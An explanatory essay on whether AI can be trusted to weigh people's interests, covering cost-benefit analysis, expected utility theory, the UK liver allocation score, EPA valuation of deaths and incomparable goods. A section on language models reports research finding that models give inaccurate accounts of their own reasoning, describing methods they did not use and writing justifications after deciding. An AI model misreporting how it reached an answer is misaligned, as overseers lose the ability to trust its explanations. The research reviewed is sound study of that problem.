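# Can AI systems be trusted to calculate trade-offs between people's interests?

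## What it means for a machine to calculate a trade-off between people

A trade-off between people's interests is a choice in which every option leaves someone worse off than another option would. Governments and hospitals face such choices whenever money or beds run short. A common method for making them is cost-benefit analysis, in which officials list each option's good and bad effects, convert them to a single unit, and choose the option with the largest net total. Machines are good at calculating totals, which raises the question of whether an AI system could do the whole analysis and whether anyone should rely on the result.

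Suppose a city has £1 million a year to run one new clinic and must choose between two proposals. A kidney clinic in the north would spare 200 dialysis patients a long journey three times a week. A general clinic in the east would give up to 6,000 residents a doctor close to home. Whichever the city picks, some people will go without a benefit they could have had.

The kidney clinic already has its staff, so its outcome is more certain than the general clinic's. The general clinic has a 70 per cent chance of hiring all the doctors it needs and serving 6,000 people. If it fails to hire them, it will serve only 3,000. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives 0.7 × 6,000 + 0.3 × 3,000, or 5,100 people. Suppose the city's analysts value a year of shorter journeys at £6,000 per dialysis patient, and a year of having a doctor nearby at £250 per resident. The kidney clinic then produces £1.2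 million of benefit and the general clinic £1.275 million. Each costs £1 million, so the net benefit is £200,000 for the kidney clinic and £275,000 for the general clinic. If the analysts had used £230 per resident instead of £250, the kidney clinic would have had the larger net benefit.

### Bentham's calculus and the five steps

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the classic model of moral calculation in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, published in 1789. He held that the value of a pleasure or pain to one person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity, or how soon it will come. Two more variables are, strictly speaking, properties of the act that causes the feeling. Fecundity is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. The seventh variable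 is extent, the number of people affected.

The procedure starts by adding up the pleasures and pains that the act brings one person, immediately and later, and subtracting the pains from the pleasures. It repeats this for everyone whose interests are at stake. The sum of the good balances minus the sum of the bad ones gives the tendency of the act for the whole community.

Bentham wrote that it was not to be expected that "this process should be strictly pursued previously to every moral ...", though legislators could keep it in view and would be more exact the closer they came to it. A bigger difficulty is that he supplied no unit for intensity. His evidence that people already reason this way is the price of land, which rises and falls with how long the owner will hold it, how certain the owner is to get it, and how soon. But this example, his best, leaves out intensity, the variable that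 depends most on who the person is. Bentham conceded that intensity never enters into the price, because it depends on the use each owner makes of the land.

Modern cost-benefit analysis fills the gap with prices. It has five steps, and the city went through all of them, some without noticing:

1. State the goal. The city has to decide whether it is after better health, easier access to care, or a smaller gap between rich and poor districts.
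2. Price the goods. The analysts chose £6,000 and £250.
3. Compare people. They treated a pound of benefit to a dialysis patient as equal to a pound of benefit to a healthy resident.
4. Combine their interests. They added everything up. A rule that put the worst-off first might have favoured the kidney patients.
5. Predict the consequences. The 70 per cent figure is a forecast about hiring, and somebody had to make it.

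The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) sets out how departments must do this for significant public spending. Officials express costs and benefits in pounds where they can, give less weight to benefits that come later, correct for over-optimism, and subtract costs from benefits to reach a "net present social value". Most of Bentham's variables have counterparts here. Discounting later benefits corresponds to propinquity, and the allowance for risk corresponds to certainty. Officials also calculate "switching values", the points at which a changed assumption would overturn the case for an option. For the clinics, the switching value is about £235 per resident, where the options tie.

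Under the same guidance, ministers and other decision makers set the objectives, and analysts take them as given. Ranking options by their totals is only the first step in choosing between them, because officials must also consider effects that have no price, the risks, and who gains and loses.

### Three meanings of "it is all calculation"

It is tempting to think that a machine must decide in this way because calculating is all that machines do. Three different claims hide in that thought:

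- The computation claim: everything a computer does is computation.
- The maximisation claim: the system explicitly scores its options against a stated objective and picks the highest score.
- The description claim: a utility function, meaning a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, can describe the system's choices.

Every program computes, so saying that a system computes reveals very little about it. A program that gives the clinic to whichever district comes first in the alphabet is computing, even though it contains no goal, prices or forecast.

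Even a program that scores its options may not choose the highest-scoring one. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) compares two procedures. The first calculates the utility of every candidate and keeps the best found so far, which works for two clinics but is impractical when there are too many candidates to inspect. The second uses prior knowledge to guide a random draw of candidates, gives each a random test that better candidates are more likely to pass, and stops at the first one that passes. Both procedures compute with the same utilities, but only the first is certain to return the highest-scoring option.

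The description claim can fail too. A program might compare two sites at a time and pick whichever is better on at least two of cost, waiting time and travel. Suppose site A ranks first on cost, second on waiting time and third on travel. Site B ranks second, third and first, and site C ranks third, first and second. The program picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so no utility function over the three sites fits these choices.

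The circle disappears if we redescribe the outcomes so that "A when B was the alternative" and "A when C was the alternative" count as different things. But with descriptions that fine, any behaviour fits some utility function, such as one that assigns one to exactly what the system did and zero to everything else. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that even an "agent" that does nothing counts as a utility maximiser in this sense. Ortega and colleagues also note that for any policy one can construct an objective that it optimises. The description claim is therefore false of some programs if the outcomes are fixed in advance, and nearly trivial if they are not.

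### When preferences fit an expected utility

Economists and philosophers have worked out exactly when the description claim holds for choices under risk. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … and so on through the list. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that preferences fit this formula if and only if they meet four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives standard test cases for each:

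- Completeness: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other. It is doubtful that everyone can rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Someone whose preferences run in a circle may pay for a series of swaps and end up with the original item and less money.
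- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Many people say that no chance of death is worth $10, and yet would cross a road to pick up a $10 note.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two options, with the same probability, does not change which is better. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400, which breaks the condition, because the two pairs differ only in a shared 66 per cent chance of $2,400.

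The numbers come from choices. Someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We can assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, though any other starting point and unit would work equally well. If a guaranteed trip to Bangkok seems as good to the traveller as a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 0.75. This method doesn't require observing the traveller's mind, and the traveller may never have thought of that number.

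The theorem therefore states only that an agent "can be represented as" maximising expected utility. The representation summarises a pattern of choices and does not show what produced them. The same is true of statistical models of machine choice. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits such a model to AI systems' decisions, and acknowledges that the systems may produce the observed pattern without ever computing the fitted values. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that utilities fitted to language models' choices predicted further choices very well, but that the models did not work detectably better for outcomes they ranked highly.

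Whether a sound decision-maker must meet all four conditions is disputed, and completeness is the hardest to defend. Its defenders argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can lose money through a series of trades, much as one with circular preferences can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that such an agent avoids these losses as long as it never accepts an offer worse than one it has already turned down. If they are right, declining to rank the two clinics would not make a machine irrational.

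### A scoring formula and a language model

The city scores each option with an explicit formula that multiplies the number of people served by a value per person, then subtracts the cost. Anyone can read the formula, find the £250, object to it and run the sum again. The formula selects the general clinic only because its score of 275,000 is higher than the alternative's 200,000.

A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and carries out tasks in words. Given the two proposals, it can write a page about their costs, benefits and probabilities that ends in a recommendation. A sum on that page may have settled the recommendation. Or the page may use the vocabulary of cost-benefit analysis without giving a total, or give a total that didn't affect the recommendation. A reader can't tell which from the prose alone.

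Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of the gap between how a model calculates and how it explains the calculation. Researchers at the company traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the answer while another determined the last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked how it got there, it wrongly described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of, although for the square root of 0.64 they did find the intermediate step it described.

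Newer models often write out their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. This improves many answers, but the text is an uncertain guide to how the model reached them. Tests of nine openly downloadable models in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the models often settled on an answer internally and then kept writing reasons. Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, examined 1,000 recent papers and judged that about 22 per cent treated such text as a real explanation of the model's behaviour. However, research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right. It may therefore be a better guide for a long appraisal with dozens of terms than for a choice between two clinics, where the model can pick a plausible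 answer without any working.

The same problem appears in moral dilemmas, in a form closer to the city's. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which a car must hit one of two groups. They scored the models' stated reasons from −1 (entirely about duties and rules) to +1 (entirely about consequences). Models that had to decide first and explain afterwards talked more about consequences than models that reasoned first, scoring 0.230 against 0.052. But they saved the larger group less reliably, scoring 0.641 against 0.792 on a measure where 1 means always. The researchers suspect, but do not claim to have established, that models deciding first fall back on associations from their training and then construct a justification.

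Stated reasons still have some value. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared justifications with choices in 13 models and found a fairly strong match overall, though a minority of models argued from high principle and then chose as if they had not. A model can also write and run a short program for the city's sum, in which case the total certainly exists and anyone can check it. The remaining difficulty is with the inputs, such as where the model got the figure of £250.

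### What warranted trust would require

Trusting a system here means relying on its decisions without checking each one. Such trust is warranted when there is good evidence that the decisions are sound, even if we haven't settled whether human judgment differs in kind from calculation. It depends on four things, and correct arithmetic doesn't guarantee any of them.

The goals have to be sound. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that expected utility theory covers how agents should pursue their preferences, not which preferences are acceptable. For example, a system could satisfy all four conditions while ranking clinics by how many votes they would win the mayor.

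The predictions have to be accurate, and they at least can be checked against what happens. If only 40 per cent of clinics forecast to have a 70 per cent chance of full staffing reach it, the forecasts are bad, even if the calculations that use them are correct.

The system has to be consistent as well as predict accurately. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency separately, using decisions that have one right answer once the model has stated a probability. In one example, a college can offer a struggling student extra support. Unneeded support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the college should offer support whenever the chance of dropping out is at least 100 ÷ (100 + 1,000), or about 9 per cent. Small language models often made choices that contradicted the probability they had just given.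 They also changed their probabilities when only the costs had changed, as if raising the cost of a dropout made it more likely. Further training helped a good deal, and the researchers describe the largest current models as fairly coherent but imperfect. The researchers also tested decisions where one of the costs is missing. The threshold can't be calculated then, so the model should point out the missing cost and decline to choose. The same applies when a city asks for a recommendation without saying how much it values having a doctor nearby.

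Finally, someone has to be answerable for errors. UK government officials have a duty to give honest and impartial advice, and they present their preferred option to politicians or other decision makers, along with its risks and the effects they could not price. A dialysis patient who loses the kidney clinic can ask who set the price at £250 and who accepted it, but has no one to ask if a machine chose the figure and nobody reviewed it.

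## Stating what the machine should maximise

The city could leave its goal vague because it was choosing once between two clinics and people could argue about the result, but a system that makes such choices thousands of times needs a written goal. For example, in March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, began using a formula to decide which adult gets the first offer of roughly a third of donated livers. About 700 people are waiting at any time and there are too few livers, so an offer to one patient means a longer wait, and sometimes death, for another. The formula uses ordinary medical statistics and no language model.

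### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

Before 2018 the local transplant centre got the first offer of a liver, and its doctors usually gave it to the sickest patient who matched on blood group and size. In 2013 a working group began looking for a better rule. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) records that the group's task was to find the rule that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins it.

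The group compared three candidates with the existing arrangements, according to the launch slides, NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*. A "need" rule gives the liver to the patient who would die soonest without it. A "utility" rule (a narrower use of the word than in decision theory) gives it to the patient who would live longest with it. A "benefit" rule gives it to the patient with the largest difference between the two predictions. The group chose benefit, and the difference became the Transplant Benefit Score. For each liver, the calculation runs like this:

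1. The system sets aside patients whose blood group is incompatible with the donor's or whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg.
2. For each remaining patient, a statistical model predicts survival without a transplant, using facts such as age, type of liver disease and blood test results.
3. A second model predicts how long the same patient would live with this particular liver before dying or losing the graft. It adds facts about the donor, such as age, cause of death and diabetes.
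4. The system subtracts the first prediction from the second.
5. It ranks the patients by the result, within some blood-group priorities, and the highest-ranked patient gets the offer. If the surgeons decline, the offer passes to the next.

The scheme started with 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor. The current policy lists 16 and 6.

Many livers never reach this calculation. The most urgent patients and people who need certain combinations of organs come first. A random draw then sends one liver in ten to people with rarer conditions, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time. Livers from donors who died when their hearts stopped, rather than from brain death, go to regional centres, where doctors choose the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, completed in October 2025, counted 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors,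 of which 2,389 came through named offers based on the score.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* methods paper of November 2021 confirms that both predictions stop at five years. The score is therefore the average time alive in the next five years with this liver, minus the average over the same period without a transplant. If half the patients of a certain kind would die after exactly one year and the other half would still be alive at five, their average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 years. That average is the same whether the survivors then live another month or another forty years.

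### What the five-year limit does to the ranking

Two invented patients show how much can depend on the limit. All figures are in years.

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Within five years, with transplant | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Within five years, without | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| **Gain within five years** | **0.8** | **2.5** |
| Whole life, with transplant | 40 | 12 |
| Whole life, without | 10 | 1.5 |
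| **Gain over whole life** | **30** | **10.5** |

With the limit, the older patient gains three times as much as the younger one and gets the liver. Removing the limit would put the younger patient first, with nearly three times the older patient's gain. The ranking changes even if every prediction in the table is correct, because the limit leaves out 29.2 of the younger patient's 30 years and only 8 of the older patient's 10.5.

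Forty years is a generous estimate for a liver recipient. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had transplants with those who did not, and found average life expectancies of roughly 9 to 11 years with a transplant and 4 to 5 without. The difference was between 5.4 and 6.6 years at every level of disease severity. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a five-year window is too short to measure even a gain of this size.

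Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose a five-year limit because their follow-up records covered only five years. They also quote a patient group that objected in 2015, three years before the algorithm launched, that the limit would understate how much younger people stood to gain.

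Dropping the cap would make the predictions less reliable. Few patients are still waiting after two years, so the statisticians already had too little data to draw the later part of the waiting-list curve, and for the updated version they estimated it with help from other registries. A thirty-year forecast would involve far more guesswork. The five-year limit gives the scheme a worse goal, but one that can be predicted more accurately, and the best compromise isn't obvious.

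### What happened to patients

Before launch, the statisticians replayed the year 2013, with its 1,287 new registrations and 629 donors, under each rule.

| Rule | Died or became too ill | Patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing arrangements | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

The benefit rule did best, but the need rule tied with it on deaths and came within 75 patient-years of it, or about 1.4 per cent. Predicting life after the transplant added very little because, as Narayanan and colleagues explain, most groups of patients can expect about 4.5 years with a new liver under the formula's five-year cap. This half of the formula therefore hardly distinguishes between them, and the score mostly measures how soon someone will die without a transplant.

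The early results were still good. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared registry data from before the change with data from the first two years after it. Deaths on the waiting list fell (p < 0.0001), survival from the date of listing rose (p = 0.005), and survival after transplant did not get worse. National offering replaced regional offering at the same time, so some of the improvement may have come from pooling the livers.

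The longer record is more mixed. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults on the ordinary list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. Since then, NHS Blood and Transplant has recorded yearly figures between 6 and 12 per cent, though Covid disrupted part of that period. Survival a year after transplant has not changed significantly.

Younger patients have waited longer. According to TechInformed's summary of a BBC report on NHS figures, people aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days before the scheme, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap later grew to more than 200 days, and for younger patients as a whole it was 156 days.

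In 2024 researchers looked for the cause by modelling the score for 1,808 patients assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit who had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the list. Patients aged 25 to 49 and patients aged 60 or over were equally ill on standard severity measures, but the median score was 706 for the younger group and 1,317 for the older. The score is in effect a number of days, out of a possible 1,826 in five years. The model predicted almost the same survival with a transplant for both groups, 1,573 days for the younger and 1,599 for the older. Without a transplant, it predicted 861 days for the younger group and 263 for the older. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer while still too well to meet the usual entry criteria, but many younger patients had to become extremely ill first.

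The scheme's defenders can reply that it was designed to prevent deaths on the waiting list, and those deaths did fall at first. Death rates on the list also became similar across age groups, which is a kind of fairness. According to agediscrimination.info, NHS Blood and Transplant responds that it makes hard choices to save as many lives as possible. If older patients die sooner than equally ill younger ones, giving them priority saves people who would have died under the old system.

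That is a strong reply about deaths, but it does little to address the harm of waiting. The score counts a day of severe illness the same as a day of good health, so surviving a three-year wait counts as no loss. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations accepted that fewer people were dying on the list but still asked for changes. One patient they quoted, who had a transplant at 39 after waiting more than three years, was too ill to work by the second year. The surgeon Nigel Heaton told the BBC that younger patients visibly deteriorate while they wait, which lowers their chances of a successful operation, and that some will die.

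### Telling a wrong prediction from a wrong goal

A formula like this can predict a patient's survival wrongly, in which case it needs better data or a better model. It can also count the wrong thing even when its predictions are correct, and better data will not fix that. The liver scheme appears to have had both faults.

The model's clearest prediction error, as Narayanan and colleagues explain, was that it expected a patient with cancer to survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Attia, Rowe and Harrison reported the error in a 2023 letter to the *Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. For about three years, patients with liver cancer rarely got livers through the score.

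The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and the two groups differed in other ways. According to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay, a published reply to the letter argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and that the cancer tends to return after an early transplant. This could explain why cancer patients as a group survive longer while waiting, but not why a tumour should lengthen the life of an otherwise identical patient.

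NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* update of May 2020 shows that the scheme's monitors had noticed the shortage of offers to cancer patients by late 2019. New estimates came into use in October 2022. Oddly, in the analysis behind them, patients without cancer who were in hospital when they joined the list had only 0.54 times the risk of otherwise similar patients at home. Better care in hospital might explain this. Narayanan and colleagues describe a similar problem in an older model, which rated people with asthma as low-risk for pneumonia because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. Officials removed the effect of hospital status from the liver score in May 2023.

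An auditor can look for both kinds of fault by copying a patient's record, changing one input and running the formula again. It is important to watch the two survival predictions as well as the final score. Three changes to the liver formula would be revealing:

- Add a tumour. If predicted survival without a transplant goes up, the prediction is suspect, and the auditor should check it against what happened to real patients.
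- Lower the age from 65 to 35. The score will probably drop, but this alone doesn't show which kind of error is to blame. The auditor has to compare predicted with actual deaths among waiting patients of each age. If young patients die sooner than the model expects, the prediction is wrong. If the predictions hold up, the auditor can keep them fixed and extend the limit from five years to ten or twenty, as far as the data allow. If the ranking then reverses, the limit was responsible.
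- Add an itch so severe that the patient can't sleep. The score does not move, because the formula has no input for it. If people think the itch should count, the fault is in the goal.

Running the formula is safer than reading its coefficients. In the 2018 version of the waiting-list model, hepatitis B patients have about 1.1 times the risk of patients with alcoholic liver disease when both have a typical level of 57 for bilirubin, a waste product that builds up as the liver fails. The hepatitis B coefficient alone suggests about 24 times the risk. The difference comes from a term that combines the type of disease with bilirubin, which makes the full ratio 23.66 × 0.47^(ln 57). NHS Blood and Transplant warns against reading such coefficients separately. Because the model combines inputs in this way, an auditor who changes one input should repeat the test on several different patients, since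 an effect that is tiny for one may be large for another.

Patients can run this test too. Sarah Meredith, whom the *Financial Times* profiled in 2023, was 31 and waiting for a liver when she discovered the score existed. She found that she had no right of appeal and that her doctors couldn't override it, and the NHS repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand how it worked. Ewen Harrison, a co-author of the *Lancet* letter, and his team built an online calculator that showed her how heavily her age counted against her. An auditor can run the same kind of test on a language model choosing between kidney patients, but has no written goal to compare the results with.

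### Measurable stand-ins

Years alive within the next five are a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Almost every stated goal contains one. The city's analysts counted residents with a doctor nearby because better health was harder to measure. A machine set to maximise that count would favour a large district of healthy people who seldom see a doctor over a smaller district full of people who need to see one every month.

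A stand-in can work well on average but badly for a particular group. In the 2013 simulation, total survival rose under the benefit rule, but the total didn't show how young patients would fare. Narayanan and colleagues point out that public discussion of such systems tends to focus on the inputs, such as whether a formula should use age, when the choice of what to predict often matters more for fairness. The liver scheme's publicity listed its inputs prominently, while the five-year limit looked like a technical detail.

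The gap also matters more when people follow the measure strictly. A doctor choosing between patients can take account of a lost job or a sleepless year without putting a number on either. Doctors still use some of this judgement for livers that go to regional centres, and PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 statement by a charity for people with a chronic bile-duct disease, calls those livers a lifeline for some of its patients. Doctors have biases too, and a patient's chances may depend on which hospital is nearest, but discretion gave some patients a chance of a liver despite a fault in the formula.

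NHS Blood and Transplant formally reviewed the scheme in 2025. PSC Support's statement describes the draft recommendations: a need-based score that includes quality of life, no use of age as an unadjusted variable, a right of appeal, and a public tool for calculating scores. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who also co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, would lead the changes with the statistician Lisa Mumford. The changes may take time, since PSC Support says some adjustments agreed earlier were still not in use after more than five years.

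Switching to a need rule would lose little if the 2013 simulation is a guide, since the need rule prevented as many deaths as the benefit rule. It would also come closer to the principle of helping the worst-off first. However, a need score based only on the risk of death would keep much of the present difference between young and old, because that risk mostly determines the current score. Ignoring age would narrow the difference, but it would make predictions worse if age affects how long people survive on the list.

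Adding quality of life is harder. The review found no well-tested way to measure it for people waiting for a liver, so the designers will need another stand-in, perhaps a questionnaire about pain, sleep and the ability to work. They will then have to decide how to weigh a year without proper sleep against days of expected survival.

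## Putting different kinds of benefit and harm on one scale

Nights of sleep and days of life have no natural common unit. Cost-benefit analysts usually give each good a price based on what people will give up for it.

Time is the easiest good to price. A driver who pays a £5 toll to save twenty minutes must value an hour at £15 or more. The same reasoning applies to the city's clinics, where a benefit of £6,000 a year per dialysis patient comes to about £38 for each of 156 visits. If the new clinic saves two hours a visit, the analysts have valued a patient's time at about £19 an hour, which they could compare with what people pay to avoid similar journeys.

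### The value of a statistical life

Few people would accept any sum for certain death, but most accept small risks in return for money or convenience. Analysts use these choices about small risks to calculate the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount a group of people would pay for small risk reductions that are expected to prevent one death among them.

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from polluted air this year, and each would pay $100 to remove it. Removing the risk should prevent 100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 death. Together they would pay 100,000 × $100 = $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in that person's risk also gives $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million.

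Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, stresses that the figure measures what people are willing to pay for a small reduction in risk, not the value of a human being. The figure also depends on how much money people have, so a poorer town might pay less to remove the same risk.

Economists can estimate the $100 from surveys, from the extra that people pay for safer cars, or from wages. US agencies have traditionally used the extra pay that workers require for riskier jobs, according to Milford's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*. Wages are an imperfect guide because dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in other ways, the people who take them may have unusual preferences, and most people are bad at judging small changes in risk, as Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*.

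The figure chosen can decide whether a policy goes ahead. Take a rule that would cost $50 million and prevent four deaths:

| Value of a statistical life | Counted benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $40 million | −$10 million |
| $12 million | $48 million | −$2 million |
| $13 million | $52 million | +$2 million |
| No price | $0 | −$50 million |

The rule breaks even at $12.5 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has recently used $12 million, at which the rule narrowly fails.

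Illness also needs a monetary value. According to Milford, the agency has usually counted the cost of treatment and the lost days of work or school but not pain and suffering, so an illness that is miserable but cheap to treat counts for little.

Health economists use a unit that includes suffering, the quality-adjusted life year. They multiply years of life by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. To find a weight, researchers can ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a certain condition. If the answer is six, the condition has a weight of 0.6. If a patient with an itch that prevents sleep waits three years for a liver, those years might count as 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 quality-adjusted life years. The patient would lose 1.2 compared with three years in full health, and the Transplant Benefit Score does not count that loss.

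Changing the unit can reverse a decision. Suppose one programme would save a 40-year-old who would live another 40 years in full health, and another would save two 80-year-olds who would each live 8 more years at a quality weight of 0.75. If every death prevented is worth $10 million, the second programme is worth twice as much as the first. Measured in quality-adjusted life years, the first is worth 40 and the second 12. An uncomfortable consequence of the weights is that ten more years for someone with a lasting disability may count for less than ten more years for someone without one.

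### When a regulator leaves deaths unpriced

In January 2026 the EPA applied the approach in the last row of the table above to its air pollution rules. It was setting emission standards for new gas turbines, which generate power for the grid and for data centres. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). Research links both ozone and PM2.5 to early death.

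To price such effects, the agency had long modelled how much a rule would reduce pollution, estimated how many deaths and illnesses that would prevent, and multiplied those numbers by dollar values. For smaller rules, it simply multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by an average benefit per ton. When it proposed stricter turbine standards in 2024, it put the long-term health benefits at up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, but the final rule included no such figure.

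In the economic analysis for the final rule, EPA (2026) argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". Averages per ton ignore where the pollution falls and who breathes it, and the effects of pollution become harder to measure as the air gets cleaner. The agency said it would keep counting tons of emissions but would not put a dollar value on the effects of PM2.5 and ozone until it had enough confidence in its models.

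It did put a dollar value on the effects on industry. With future sums discounted at 3 per cent a year, stricter limits on some turbines would cost $19.4 million between 2025 and 2032. Looser limits on others would save between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, mostly in fuel. The tables therefore show a net saving of at least $33.8 million, while the health effects are described only in words.

The agency's worry about precision has some basis, since changing the value per death from $12 million to $13 million changes whether the $50 million rule is judged worthwhile. But an analyst can deal with that by giving a range and the break-even value. The EPA had done something similar in 2024, when it took low and high estimates of the death rate from two studies, one covering 1.6 million Americans and the other 68.5 million.

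Resources for the Future objects that costs are uncertain too. In the turbine analysis, for example, EPA lacked data on what better combustion controls would cost for smaller turbines, so it used the cost of a different technology and acknowledged that the result was probably too high. It could have treated deaths the same way, by giving a rough estimate with a warning.

An EPA spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026) said that not putting a dollar value on health is different from not valuing it. Caroline Cecot, a law professor, rejects this defence in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, arguing that benefits without a dollar value predictably get less weight than costs that have one.

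Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that presidential orders require the cost-benefit analyses, while the Clean Air Act largely tells the agency to set standards without weighing industry's costs against priced health benefits. A rule can therefore be upheld without a dollar figure for the lives it saves. A program told to maximise the net total has no separate standard to rely on. It adds up only the benefits and harms that have prices, so it counts anything without a price as zero.

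The stakes in the turbine rule may be small. Based on the yearly figures, total emissions of nitrogen oxides from 2027 to 2032 could fall by about 765 tons or rise by about 220, depending on how many turbines use the looser limits, so the health effect the EPA left unpriced might even have been a harm. But the EPA has since left health benefits unpriced in other rules, including weaker standards for waste incinerators and, as the National Law Review reports, the repeal of tighter limits on toxic emissions from power plants.

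Much larger changes followed. In September 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for power plants, which would also have reduced ordinary air pollution in later years. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that the health benefits lost through the repeal are worth more than double the savings the agency claimed. The institute expects the repeal, together with completed and planned changes to vehicle standards, to cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050. These model estimates depend on forecasts of energy demand decades ahead. But even if the estimate of health benefits lost through the power plant repeal were cut by nearly half, it would still exceed the claimed savings.

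### Goods with no common scale

The EPA stopped putting a dollar value on health because it thought its estimates were too uncertain, which implies that better research could make them usable. Some philosophers go further and argue that certain pairs of goods have no correct exchange rate, so research could not discover one.

Their best-known case for this is the small-improvement argument. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a version by the philosopher Ruth Chang that compares apple pie with lemon sorbet. Applied to the city's clinics, it runs as follows:

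1. The general clinic is neither better nor worse than the kidney clinic.
2. The general clinic would be better if it opened for an extra half-hour a week.
3. Even with the extra half-hour, the general clinic is not better than the kidney clinic.
4. If the two original clinics were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other. The extra half-hour does not do this, so they are not equally good.
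5. The general clinic is therefore not better than the kidney clinic, not worse, and not equally good.

Giving each clinic a single score cannot reproduce these judgments. If neither original clinic is better, both must get the same score, say 10. The improved general clinic must then score more than 10, which ranks it above the kidney clinic and contradicts the third step. Cases like this are the most persuasive examples of how completeness, one of the four conditions for expected utility, can fail.

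Philosophers usually call the relation in the last step incomparability. Chang thinks that name is misleading, because people can still compare the options and choose between them for good reasons. She calls the relation parity and treats it as a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. She also distinguishes parity from the lack of a common unit. There is no unit for the pleasure of watching television or of falling in love, yet most people could easily say which matters more.

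Goodman argues that parity is a problem for the way engineers train AI systems. Training normally needs an objective that reduces every good and bad feature of a result to one number. If two options are on a par, no such number can represent how they compare, so Goodman concludes that AI cannot resolve the choice and should not try. He argues that learning the number from people's behaviour would not help, because someone facing options on a par may have no settled preference until they choose.

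His main example is a hiring program that has to be fair to men and women. One definition of fairness requires that, among candidates given a 70 per cent chance of success, 70 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women succeed. Others require that men and women who turn out to be good candidates have the same average score, and that those who turn out not to be good also have the same average score. Except in special cases, no program can satisfy all of these definitions, so the designers have to give up at least one.

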